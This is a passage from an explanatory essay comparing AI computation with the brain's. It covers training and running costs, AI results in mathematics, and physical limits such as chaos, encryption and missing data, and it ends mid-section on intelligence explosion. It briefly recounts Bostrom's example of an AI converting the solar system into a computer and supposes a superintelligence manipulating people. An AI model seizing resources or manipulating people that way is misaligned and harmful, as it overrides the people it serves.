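Language models can now reason and hold a conversation, and the computation they use is much easier to estimate than a brain's. Anyone who knows a model's size can work it out with a short calculation.

### One model worked through

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) gives the size of one large model: 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. The model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. (The company replaced it with Mistral Large 4 in October 2026.) At two operations for each active parameter, a token takes about

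2 × 41 × 10^9 ≈ 8 × 10^10 FLOP

Long texts take more computation per token, because the model also compares each new token with earlier ones. At 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words, the model writes some 30 times as fast as people talk and performs about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is roughly a hundredth of the middle estimate for the brain and just below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. On B200 chips running at a tenth of their peak speed, its share of the chips' power would be about 18 watts, which happens to be close to what a brain uses.

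The factor of 100 shows that fluent writing and a wide knowledge of facts need much less than 10^15 FLOP/s. It does not measure how much better designed the model is, because the brain also uses its computation to see, move a body and keep learning, while a model's parameters stay fixed as it runs.

The largest published estimate of the computation used to train a single model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4. On the middle estimate for the brain, that is as much computation as the brains of 500 people use by the age of 32. Carlsmith's full range for the brain puts the number between 5 and 50,000 people. The computation used for training could also run a model of Mistral's size at 100 tokens a second for nearly two million years.

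In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) points out an odd difference between people and AI. Raising a competent engineer to age 20 takes about 20 times the computation of a year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, that the ratio of training to a year's work might be several hundred million. One proposed explanation is that a brain with so many synapses would ideally learn for millions of years, far longer than people live. Byrnes thinks this explains only a small part of the difference, partly because people's skills level off well within a lifetime.

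### Forecasts from brain-sized hardware

Moravec, whose estimate for the retina came from robot vision, made the best-known forecast of this kind. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated the brain's speed at 10^14 instructions per second and expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s. Hardware of roughly that speed arrived on time. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

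The abilities did not arrive at the same time as the hardware. Moravec had expected them to come in a particular order. He compared human skills to a landscape slowly flooded by rising water, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social life on the peaks. He reasoned that brains are probably bad at abstract thought for their size, because evolution has had very little time to improve it, compared with hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving.

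Computers can beat the best human chess players with much less computation than a human brain uses. Moravec estimated that IBM's Deep Blue used about a thirtieth of a brain's computation when it beat the world champion in 1997. Later programs needed far less. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain" can play chess better than any person. As a rough check, Byrnes compares a strong chess network, which has under 50 million parameters, to a honey bee, which has perhaps a billion synapses.

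In 1999 Moravec expected that by 2010 robots would be able to vacuum, dust, carry parcels and take out the rubbish. Robot vacuum cleaners are common, but a single machine that does all those jobs in an ordinary home is not. Language is harder to place on his map. The map puts social interaction, which includes conversation, among the hardest abilities for machines, yet language models learned much of conversation before robots could reliably clear a table. The huge amount of written text probably helped, since nobody had collected a comparable record of people working with their hands.

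Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), also written for Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The estimate combined several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest was one human lifetime of learning, about 10^24 FLOP. The highest was evolution, about 10^41 FLOP, which counts the activity of every nervous system over roughly a billion years. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. Most of the rest went to anchors in between, based on how much training a network about the size of a brain would need.

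Training runs have since passed the lowest anchor. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 lifetimes. GPT-4 could pass professional exams but couldn't do most professional jobs unaided. So, as Cotra had expected, a lifetime's computation was not enough with the methods of the time.

AI can now do research mathematics after much less training computation than Cotra's middle anchors would suggest for an AI able to do science. OpenAI hasn't published a training figure for its GPT-6 Astra, but the largest data centre by computing capacity could perform only about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, so nobody is likely to have gone far beyond 10^28. Cotra was forecasting a much broader ability than mathematics, though, and no system yet does the whole range of work she had in mind. Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022)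 guessed, with significant uncertainty, that 10 to 100 trillion parameters might be needed. Outsiders can't check this against the leading companies' best models, because the companies keep the models' sizes secret.

An ability that needed the top anchor, 10^41 FLOP, would be infeasible for a very long time. Even on the most efficient conventional chip that Ho and colleagues think possible, that much computation would take as much energy as the world now uses in about 35,000 years.

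### How the requirement moves

Any figure for how much computation an ability needs depends on the best method found so far. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Epoch AI researchers, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen nearly threefold a year since 2012, halving about every eight months (with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months).

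The rate at which the computation needed for a given ability falls is in dispute. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, argued in a blog post that it might fall as much as 60-fold a year for abilities that another model has already reached. This "catch-up" progress should be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers can train on a stronger model's answers and know which methods worked. Some of it may be illusory, if developers of small models train them specifically to do well on the tests.

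Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, matching that ability two years later would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which only a few companies can afford. If it falls 60-fold a year, matching it would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a seventh of the computation a human brain does in a lifetime.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, switched off the main inventions of 2012 to 2023 one at a time in small models. Even with other inventions from the literature added, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work implied. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of training. A single yearly rate of software progress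 can therefore mislead, because software has improved much more for companies with giant data centres than for someone with one graphics card.

Trained models have also become smaller. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the smallest model scoring above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, a 142-fold reduction. A multiple-choice exam overstates the ability of small models, which tend to know fewer obscure facts, but the computation needed to reach this score still fell greatly.

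Developers can also use more computation to train a program so that it needs less when it runs. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using programs that learned the board game Hex by playing against themselves. Jones found that with ten times as much training, a program could play equally well while examining about a fifteenth as many positions. This held until the program was hardly searching at all.

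Nobody has shown that language models follow the same rate, but it helps in estimating when to trade training computation for more computation per answer. Take a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP that spends 10^15 FLOP on each answer of about 10,000 tokens. Training it with a tenth as much computation would save 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but each answer would need 15 times as much computation to be as good. The extra computation would cancel the saving after about 32 billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users reaches that number quickly, so it should train heavily. Someone who wants the answer to one very hard question should be willing to run a model for a long time.

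Language models improve when they run for longer on each question. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1-Zero model correctly answered 71% of the questions in a hard American school mathematics competition. When the model tried each question 64 times and gave its most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%. This kind of voting works for questions with a numerical answer, but it doesn't help with proofs, because two correct proofs may look completely different. A person or program has to check them.

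### What the hardest results cost to run

The best evidence on cost comes from testing AI models on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and no human help or internet access. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

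GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems, and the other four models settled none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, but its whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled three more. Individual solutions cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together came to more than $220,000, or $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. The price of a success is therefore a poor guide to the price of succeeding, a point that also applies to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). OpenAI put the tokens needed to solve ten long-standing problems at roughly $2,000 in total. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. (He took the $2,000 to be the cost of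 each problem, but OpenAI's text gives it as the total.)

The test also shows a limit to substituting longer runs for a better model. Astra solved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. GPT-5.6 Sol costs about half as much per token, so $300 bought about twice as many tokens, but it solved neither conjecture. Of the conjectures Astra never settled, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, for a total of 172. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 172 would put the average chance of success per attempt below about 2%, so more attempts would have been a slow way to make progress.

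A stronger model did better. Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the additional solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

Some of the computation goes to checking answers rather than finding them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier Erdős problem for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof. The version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the 18-page proof could cite.

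The largest run with published figures was on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they can, and that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Staff first assigned agents to several famous problems. About 100 of them solved a simpler version of the problem, without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. People also had each group's best ideas shared with the other groups. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens.

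OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is consistent with Willison's figures, which imply $50 per million output tokens at Astra's public prices, or $6.5 million for the 130 billion tokens. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team found the Lean version of the proof doesn't match the written paper, although the team's leader thinks the Lean code does solve the problem.

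These costs allow a rough comparison with the brain. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its model, so the table uses an assumed 10^12 FLOP per token, roughly ten times the figure for Mistral's model. The first three rows are calculated as if all the money went on output tokens. Brain time is how long a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take to perform the same number of operations.

| Result | Cost | Output tokens | FLOP | Brain time |
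|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest Erdős solution | $47 | 0.9 million | 9 × 10^17 | 16 minutes |
| Dearest Erdős solution | $1,384 | 28 million | 3 × 10^19 | 8 hours |
| OpenAI's ten problems together | About $2,000 | 80 million | 8 × 10^19 | 22 hours |
| Navier–Stokes | Millions of dollars | 130 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4 years |

The figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. They leave out training, failed attempts, and the computation for reading, which may be large when thousands of agents read one another's messages. But if they are roughly right, a machine used about as much computation as one brain does over a doctoral degree to settle a question that had occupied specialists for 90 years.

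### What might need more than a brain

In a well-known example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, turns the solar system into a giant computer made of "computronium", matter arranged to compute as much as possible. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) recalls the example because the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step is valid.

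Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computation he used, as Grey Enlightenment complains in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). But a site the size of Anthropic and Amazon's in Indiana, using about 1,000 megawatts and performing 10^13 FLOP per joule, could match at most ten million brains. Uranos, Sandberg's computer around a star, could match about 3 × 10^30 brains. One brain may have been enough, since Understanding AI also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still checking.

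Detailed physical simulation is a better candidate. Suppose a program follows every atom in a bacterium, about 10^11 of them counting the water, and spends 1,000 FLOP on each atom at every step. Atoms vibrate so fast that each step can cover only about two femtoseconds. Simulating one second of the bacterium's life would then take 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4 and as much as a brain performs in 1.6 million years. This simulation treats atoms as balls joined by springs. Calculating how their electrons behave takes far more computation. With one standard accurate method, the work grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long.

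People often want to know only the outcome of a process, and it may be possible to predict that without simulating the process. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the folded shape of many proteins in minutes on a single chip, without simulating the folding. It learned from the roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out. Where no such record exists, as with a new kind of material or a drug's effects over ten years, simulation or experiment may be the only way to find the outcome.

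People, too, can be simulated in detail or predicted by rougher methods. Simulating a million people down to single neurons and their spikes would take 10^24 FLOP/s by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, which would draw about 220 gigawatts on present chips. But a shopkeeper can predict fairly well what a thousand customers will buy, using one brain and no model of anyone's neurons. Detailed simulations would be worth the computation only for questions on which rougher methods fail.

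Very wide search can use any amount of computation, but skill often replaces it. When DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish in 2017, it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second. Its network was better at judging which moves deserved attention. Extra search also brings diminishing returns. In Jones's experiments, a Hex program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. (Some searches have no known short cut at all, which is a limit of the problem rather than of the machine.)

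Many minds working together need more computation than one brain almost by definition, but the total can be modest. OpenAI's 10,000 agents together produced about 400,000 tokens a second, or 40 each if all of them ran throughout. On the assumption used in the table, that takes about as much computation as 400 brains, or only about 33 with a model the size of Mistral's. OpenAI didn't report what a smaller group would have achieved in the same time, so it is hard to know how much the number of agents mattered.

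Present hardware could already support a much larger collective. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly as much as a human brain. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.4 million H100s, so its raw computation is roughly that of 1.4 million brains. For comparison, the world employs about nine million researchers.

### Whether there is a threshold

A slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can, given enough time. The Navier–Stokes run would have taken a single RTX 4090 about 50 years at its rated speed, if it had enough memory. An ability therefore requires a fast computer only when there is a deadline, as in catching a ball or replying before the other person walks away.

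Memory is a firmer requirement. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably program a 286, a computer chip from 1982, to think as well and as fast as a person. He added that human programmers might eventually do the same with a home computer from 1995. Byrnes objects that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he doubts can hold enough knowledge for the world we live in. The chip is also too slow to process video as it arrives.

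The strongest evidence for a practical threshold is that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), including arithmetic, where small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring method creates much of the effect. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. If it improves steadily to 90% per digit, its score for whole answers jumps to 59%.

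The jump in accuracy is real for anyone who needs correct sums, whatever causes it. But the model size at which it happens depends on current methods and can fall as they improve. The size needed to pass MMLU, for example, fell a hundredfold within two years.

Byrnes's estimate is lower than most. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. This estimate covers running the AI, not training it, and assumes that researchers have found the right algorithm, which nobody has yet done, and spent about three years improving it. The median forecast on the website Metaculus was that a human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, about 3,600 times what the card can do.

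His argument starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes. He prefers the low end of each range, 10^14 synapses and one FLOP per spike, and gets 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He would then cut this by perhaps a factor of 100, because a program that uses the brain's methods needn't imitate its neurons, but he admits he doesn't justify that factor. To be cautious, he settles on an upper limit of 10^14 FLOP/s, about the speed of the card.

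To estimate memory, Byrnes guesses that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, and that this would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold around 10 gigabytes, which fits in the 24 gigabytes of fast memory on an RTX 4090. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes but kept his headline probabilities. Anything beyond 24 gigabytes would have to be stored in slower parts of the computer, which could work if, as he argues, most of what people know is not in use at any moment.

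A different objection, from a commenter on Byrnes's post, is that the card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers, whereas few of a brain's synapses are active at any instant. A program that worked like a brain might therefore run far below that speed. Byrnes thinks that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and make up for it with more hardware.

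Present models partly support Byrnes's view. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, an RTX 4090 has enough arithmetic to produce about 1,000 tokens a second from Mistral Large 3. With 4-bit parameters, the card's memory could supply the active ones fast enough for about 50 tokens a second, still well above the speed of speech. But all 675 billion parameters take up about 340 gigabytes, so 15 such cards are needed to hold the model. Storage is therefore the obstacle to running this model on one consumer chip, and it is also the part of his estimate that Byrnes has had to revise tenfold.

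## Problems that more computation does not solve

Some problems would be too large even for a machine working at the limits of physics. If Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop had been running since the Big Bang, it would have performed about 2^227 operations. A 256-bit secret key has 2^256 possible values. Even if testing a key took only one operation, the laptop would have tried about one key in 500 million.

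Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys, so a defender can easily stay ahead of an attacker by using a longer key. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same speed limit to all the matter in the universe. At the laptop's rate, the roughly 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter we can observe would have performed about 2^403 operations since the Big Bang. That is too few to try every possible key of 512 bits, which is only 64 bytes.

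These figures assume that the computer tries keys one at a time. A quantum computer can search 2^256 keys in about 2^128 steps, a tiny fraction of what Lloyd's laptop could do, so a better method can help more than adding hardware. But a quantum search for a 512-bit key would need 2^256 steps, which is again too many for the laptop.

### Exact answers and good ones

The computation needed for many planning problems also grows exponentially with their size. A round trip through 20 towns has about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. The best general method known for finding the shortest one doesn't check them all, but the computation it needs still roughly doubles with each extra town. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more towns in the same time.

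Finding the shortest route through a set of places is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly. Even if no such method exists, that only rules out finding the exact answer quickly in every case, which drivers seldom need. In 2006, mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. For a tour of 1.9 million places around the world, the best known route is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one, which would be 500 metres on a 1,000-kilometre route.

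Good approximations can be hard to find. Suppose a planner has a long list of rules and a set of switches. Each rule names settings for three switches, and the planner satisfies it by matching at least one. Tossing a coin for every switch satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average, because a rule fails only if all three settings are wrong. In 1997, Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard, even when some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even a superintelligence could not quickly guarantee more than seven-eighths. It could still do far better on most lists it encountered, as existing programs do on industrial problems with millions of rules.

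Mathematicians have proved that a few problems take exponential time to solve. One is working out who wins with perfect play in a version of chess extended to boards of any size. Chess programs still beat the best human players because they only have to play better than their opponents.

Some problems remain unsolvable however much computation is available. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Programmers can still prove that many programs stop, including most of the ones they care about.

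### Pinball

A problem can also defeat a machine when the rules are simple and the arithmetic is cheap, because nobody knows the starting point exactly. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows by a factor g at each step, an initial error e reaches size E after

N = log(E/e) / log g

steps. Because of the logarithms, measuring the starting point ten times more accurately always adds the same number of steps, however accurate the measurement already was.

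*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between the disks are L = 5 centimetres wide. If two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit it where its surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is at least five times the original distance.

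| Error at launch | Bounces before the error exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| A hundredth of a millimetre | 5 |
| The width of an atom, 10^-10 metres | 12 |
| 10^-17 metres | 22 |

Heninger concludes that even an arbitrarily intelligent machine could not predict more than 12 bounces, because the uncertainty principle prevents it from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit is too strict, because for an 80-gram ball crossing the gap at a metre per second, the quantum limit is about 10^-17 metres. Heat makes the disks vibrate by more than that, so the true maximum is probably between 12 and 22 bounces. The correction still supports his main point, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

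Chaos limits control much less than it limits prediction. Heninger explains that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that bring it back, which keeps it away from the disks. A machine that could measure the ball and nudge it after every bounce might not even need to avoid the disks. The limit applies to a prediction made at launch, but this machine would only have to predict one bounce at a time. An error of a hundredth of a millimetre would grow to a twentieth of a millimetre before the next correction.

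In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything. They accept that it could do so at many tasks, but argue that others have a low ceiling on performance that no amount of intelligence can raise. They add that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details are not. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also change unpredictably.

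The human brain may be one of these systems. Heninger and Johnson say that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but don't always, and that nobody knows how far this affects the brain as a whole. If chaos makes people's choices unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate them precisely. It could still use cruder methods, as advertisers and fraudsters do. They succeed without knowing how any particular person will respond, because they can approach many people and adjust to the replies.

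A comment on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that someone with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans, and that it would choose ones that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events. For example, a farmer who can't know next summer's rainfall can still dig a reservoir.

### Weather forecasts

According to Heninger and Johnson, weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a prediction based on past weather at the same place. Short-range forecasts have improved at a steady rate even though computers have improved exponentially. Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because the problem gets exponentially harder.

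The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the weather might be even less predictable than the formula for pinball suggests, because errors grow faster at small scales. In a simple theory of turbulence, an error in eddies half as wide takes only 0.63 times as long to spread to the next size up. If the last stage takes T days, all the stages together take

T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7T

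For example, if T is 5 days, the total is less than 14 days even with infinitely many stages. Better measurements would then add almost nothing to the total beyond some point.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the usual limit of about two weeks on weather prediction. They note that Lorenz's model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged. Newer simulations put the limit a little higher. One study they cite found that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

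Researchers ran a test with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the weather that followed. They worked backwards through the model to find small changes to the starting conditions that would have improved the forecast, and repeated the process many times. The average error at ten days fell by 86%. In a set of 61 cases with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

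No forecaster could use this method, because it works out the starting conditions from the weather that followed them. Vonich and Hakim claim only that starting conditions exist from which a model can forecast more than a month ahead, and leave open whether anyone could identify them in time.

Even that claim may apply more to GraphCast than to the atmosphere. The method could adjust about ten million numbers in each case, and some of the changes probably cancelled out GraphCast's own faults. The improved starting conditions reduced the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%. On average, the changes also strengthened the same circulation of air in the tropics, as a correction for a constant fault would.

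AI weather models may also leave out the process that limits prediction. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that tiny errors in one such model grew more slowly than in physics-based simulations, so the model wrongly implied that the weather could be predicted without limit. Researchers are still discussing whether this is a feature or a bug, the question in the subtitle of *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). The version of GraphCast in the 2020 test divides the world into squares about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, far too large to show a thunderstorm.

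Forecasters lack an accurate enough record of the air at the start of a forecast. Computing power was not the obstacle, since a single GPU could improve one set of starting conditions in about four hours.

### What the data do not contain

Sometimes the data contain no information about the answer. Suppose a spy encrypts a 20-letter message by shifting each letter by a secret random amount, and never reuses the shifts. A computer that tried every set of shifts would produce every possible 20-letter message, with no way to tell which one the spy wrote. Even an unlimited computer could not recover the message, although it could eventually find a 256-bit key by trying every possible key.

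The general rule is a theorem of information theory. If Y is some data about a fact X, and Z is anything calculated from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the number of bits of information that Y gives about X. Calculation can bring out what the data contain but can't add to it.

The dispute is about how much information ordinary data contain. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140. One day the stars start to flicker, sending one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received a grid of about four million bits, and a new grid comes every ten years. By studying the grids, they work out the physics of the universe the grids came from. Eventually they outwit the slow-thinking aliens in that universe, for whom the second half of the story lasts only three days.

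Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information his senses gave him. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that there is a limit to what can be learned from data, since one extra bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he thinks this limit is far above what people achieve.

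The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, tested the claim about the apple. From two or three frames, a superintelligence might work out that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. Later frames would mostly repeat this information. It couldn't tell that masses attract each other, because two apples dropped side by side fall downwards, not towards each other. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is several billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, and in ten seconds it would move each apple about a nanometre. (The post gives a tenth of this distance.)

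Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between lead balls in 1798, using a delicate balance and a box to keep out draughts. titotal argues that such an experiment can't happen by accident, because scientists have to isolate what they want to measure. General relativity is even harder to detect. Its early evidence included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's post turn out to be computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity, so a machine that deduced general relativity from them would be wrong about the world they show.

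Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly about what counts as success. Yudkowsky says only that the machine would be considering general relativity, while titotal takes him to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely. A machine that listed every simple theory of physics would be considering general relativity before it saw any apple. Titotal has the better argument on the more useful question, which is whether the frames would give the machine good reason to believe the theory. A webcam frame may contain a million bytes, far more than it takes to write down Einstein's equations, but almost none of those bytes depend on whether the equations are true.

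Even in *That Alien Message*, people later supplement the grids by reading the aliens' physics papers, and they learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. A real AI could similarly read about centuries of human experiments. titotal agrees that an AI could draw conclusions from them much faster than people did. It would still have to make any relevant measurement that nobody had made.

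Missing data already limit AI weather forecasting. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* cites research in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models did. The AI models are trained on past weather, which by definition contains no extremes beyond the record.

### Whether intelligence levels off

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued more broadly that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that a mind's surroundings limit what it can achieve. He cited as evidence a "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

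Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible world, and in nearly all of them the past is no guide to the future. Our world has patterns, so some methods work better than others across a wide range of problems. He gives the example of a simple rule for predicting a possibly biased coin. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads next time at

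(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next flip is heads. It does well with any biased coin and only slightly worse than the best guess with a fair one. But if the coin alternates between heads and tails, a person soon notices the pattern, which the rule can never use. In this sense the person is more general than the rule, and a machine could be more general than a person.

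Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. MIRI replied that human brains are all very similar, so the differences between people are little evidence of what other designs could do. No human could have reinvented the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the best players, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself. This shows that human ability is not the limit in every field. But Go suits machines unusually well. It involves no unpredictable processes like weather and no missing measurements, so a program can simulate the game perfectly and play millions of games quickly.

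In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* (AI Podcast), Chollet accepted that self-improvement is real but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This argument is about how fast intelligence can grow and doesn't show how high it can go.

In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey argues that AI will reach a limit at some multiple of human ability. He points out that chess programs quickly surpassed people, then improved more slowly near a rating of 3,500. Below the post, Jeff Arle announced his 2025 paper, *The Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis*. An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches without crossing. Saying that intelligence has one tells us little unless we know how high it is.

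In chess, the ceiling is far above the best human play. The highest human rating ever is 2,882, and under the rating formula a player with that rating would be expected to score about 3% against a program rated 3,500. Two chess players who make almost no mistakes usually draw, and this peculiarity of the game may be another reason the programs' ratings have levelled off.

A limit on intelligence would not make machines harmless. MIRI's reply calls the mistake of thinking it would "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it. Likewise, a machine could be far better than people at science or strategy without being anywhere near the best possible. Buteau explains in *AGI may be a phase not the finish line* that *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes superintelligence from the theoretical limit of intelligence,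 "Universal AI". The paper defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms large groups of human experts working together over long periods, which is far below that limit.

This reply shows only that the ceiling could be far away. Estimating how far requires evidence about each kind of task. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on research on human expertise to conclude that AI could improve substantially on people despite real limits to prediction. Results from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments in forecasting world events suggest the same. The best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary ones were 100 days ahead, so most people were well short of what the available information allowed, although the best forecasters may have been close to it.

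*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) is an April Fools' paper that parodies the more sweeping arguments by giving seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "larger" has no clear meaning, since size could refer to height, weight or volume. Another is that people can already be any size, because they can stand on chairs or on one another's shoulders. A third is that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone.

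Each joke copies the form of a real argument about intelligence. Arguments of that form must be faulty, because they would also rule out lorries. The parody doesn't prove that superintelligence is possible, since we have no existing example of it as we do of lorries. It also doesn't undermine the pinball calculation, which applies to one task and not to intelligence in general.

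## What the ceilings mean for an intelligence explosion

How far an intelligence explosion could go depends on how much room today's AI has to improve, but the explosion's speed is a separate question.

### How much room is left

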